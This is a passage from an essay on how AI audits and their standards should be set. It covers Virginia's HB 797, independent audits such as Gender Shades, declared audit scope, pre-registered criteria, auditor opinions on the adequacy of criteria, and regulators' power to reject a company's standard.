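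The conflict-of-interest rules also became weaker. Earlier versions of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It still keeps former employees of the company off an audit for 12 months if they had material responsibility for what the audit covers.

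Virginia has decided much less. Its HB 797 originally proposed that the state's information technology agency license verification organisations, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The final act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only requires the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether such a system is feasible. The commission had to consider, among other things, whether measurable metrics for AI risk exist, and report by November 1, 2026. The act's text leaves the commission free to advise against licensing legislation, although Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes the act as an instruction to recommend it.

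State legislators make up the Virginia commission. JCOTS's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024) lists that year's members as seven delegates and five senators. Cliff Hayes, who sponsored HB 797, chaired it in August 2026. Developers therefore have no seats, but the members will need outside advice on which metrics work, and developers will be among the people best able to give it.

### Outsiders who don't ask permission

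Journalists, academics and campaigners can audit a product without the company's consent, which leaves the company no say in the questions. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' programs for recognising a person's sex from a photograph. It separated the results by sex and skin colour, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden most of this gap.

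The audit also seems to have changed the products. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested them again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the three companies had reduced their errors for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, still had error rates of about 31% and 22% for the same group. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the three companies may have been improving their programs anyway. But the difference suggests publicity mattered, even though no law required the companies to respond.

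The main weakness is that outsiders may lack access. They could test these programs because the companies sold them to the public. They can't test a model that a developer uses only internally, and a company can block their access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying that their methods broke its rules on collecting data. Raji, Xu and colleagues discuss both restricted access and the threat of legal retaliation as obstacles in their 2022 survey of outside oversight.

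Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. That would help researchers who already have access to a product. They would need a separate right to see internal models or confidential test results, and a government that granted it would have to decide who qualifies. Outside audits are probably most useful alongside official ones, to find questions that the official standard missed.

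### What only the company can supply

No one else can write a complete standard without facts from the audited party. An AI auditor needs a full list of the developer's models, including those that only its staff use, and of its past incidents and known hazards. The auditor also needs the results of all the developer's own tests, because a developer that discloses only its best result can mislead even an auditor who sets the criteria. The developer's engineers should be able to point out when a proposed test is impossible or the auditor has misunderstood the system.

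None of this requires the company to choose the pass mark. A developer can explain that a test will produce 5% more false alarms, for example, and leave a regulator to decide whether the extra safety is worth it. In practice the explanation and the decision are hard to separate, since whoever describes what is feasible can influence what everyone else considers reasonable. A company will also be less candid if each disclosure can lead to a stricter rule. Both problems would remain if the company lost its right to draft the standard, so safeguards that work whoever drafts it are worth having.

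### Publish the scope and what it leaves out

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose, as part of a method for auditing AI agents, that every record an important conclusion depends on must state whether the observation was completed, what population it came from, and what was excluded and why. If a record doesn't state this scope, the auditor can't use it to support a conclusion about anything beyond what was observed.

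They illustrate this need with a register of 3,413 public web addresses. The organisation that kept the register had to exclude 82 addresses because its copies of those pages might have been incomplete. Of those copies, 74 were exactly the largest size that its software would read. Cryptographic checks could have proved that nobody had altered them, but each would still have been evidence about only the beginning of a page.

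Facebook's privacy assessments show how the rule could help with an ordinary audit. The rule would have required PwC's report to list independently operated companies among the exclusions and give the reason. The FTC had to write to Facebook to learn this. The rule would be even more useful if the company also had to publish a list of all its products, because readers could then see how much of the business was excluded.

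Ghanem and Al-Bander analysed their method on paper and with a mathematical model, so they haven't shown that auditors would follow the rule or that readers would pay attention to it. The web register does show that the problem is real. But even a perfectly declared scope can be poor, and they acknowledge that a highly independent but badly designed audit would provide only "well-attested irrelevance".

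### Fix the criteria before testing

A company that commits to its criteria in advance can't test itself against ten sets of criteria and publish only the best result. Medicine has the most relevant evidence, because researchers increasingly have to register a trial's main outcome before they know the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. The treatment showed a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard.

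Other things changed over those years, including standard care, which improved and made it harder for new treatments to do better. But the drop is large and is what we would expect if researchers had previously been able to choose a favourable outcome after seeing the data. There is no similar study of AI audits.

This safeguard conflicts somewhat with letting the auditor widen the scope as issues emerge. One solution is to let the auditor add criteria but not remove any, and to require that it also report the results for the original criteria. The auditor also needs to see the company's private tests, in case the company chose criteria it already knew it would meet.

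### Require an opinion on the criteria

Auditors could be required to give two opinions, one on whether the company met the criteria and one on whether the criteria are adequate for the audit's purpose. Accountants already have to consider whether the criteria are suitable before they accept an engagement, but readers rarely see their reasoning. Publishing the second opinion would open that reasoning to criticism.

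The auditor could make this concrete by also reporting the result under a stricter alternative. In the earlier hiring example, an auditor who thought the pooled impact ratio was inadequate could publish it alongside the ratio for each job. This would add very little work, and readers could see the difference without understanding auditing.

Auditors may resist judging a client's standard, because the client won't enjoy paying for criticism and the auditors could be sued if they approve criteria that later prove inadequate. They might protect themselves with vague language. The 2019 Facebook order comes close to requiring auditors to judge the standard, but it also changed several other things, so we can't tell how much the assessor's duty to identify gaps contributed.

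### Let the regulator reject the standard

A regulator that can refuse a company's standard gives the company an incentive to propose a reasonable one. The European Commission used this kind of power when it ruled that an international AI management standard didn't fit the AI Act. But approval may become a formality or, worse, make a weak standard look official.

Banking provides the best test of regulatory approval. German supervisors had approved the banks' risk models, but the models' forecasts tended to be too low, and this emerged only when researchers compared them with actual defaults. So a regulator should be able to withdraw approval after comparing a standard's predictions with the outcomes.

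European regulators can now do something similar for cars, using the meters that record fuel consumption on the road. For catastrophic AI risks, a regulator may have no outcomes to count until it is too late, so it would have to rely on incidents and near misses. For each one, it could check whether the developer's framework had covered the danger and whether the developer had passed its last audit. Repeated incidents at companies that had passed their audits would be a good reason to reject their standards.
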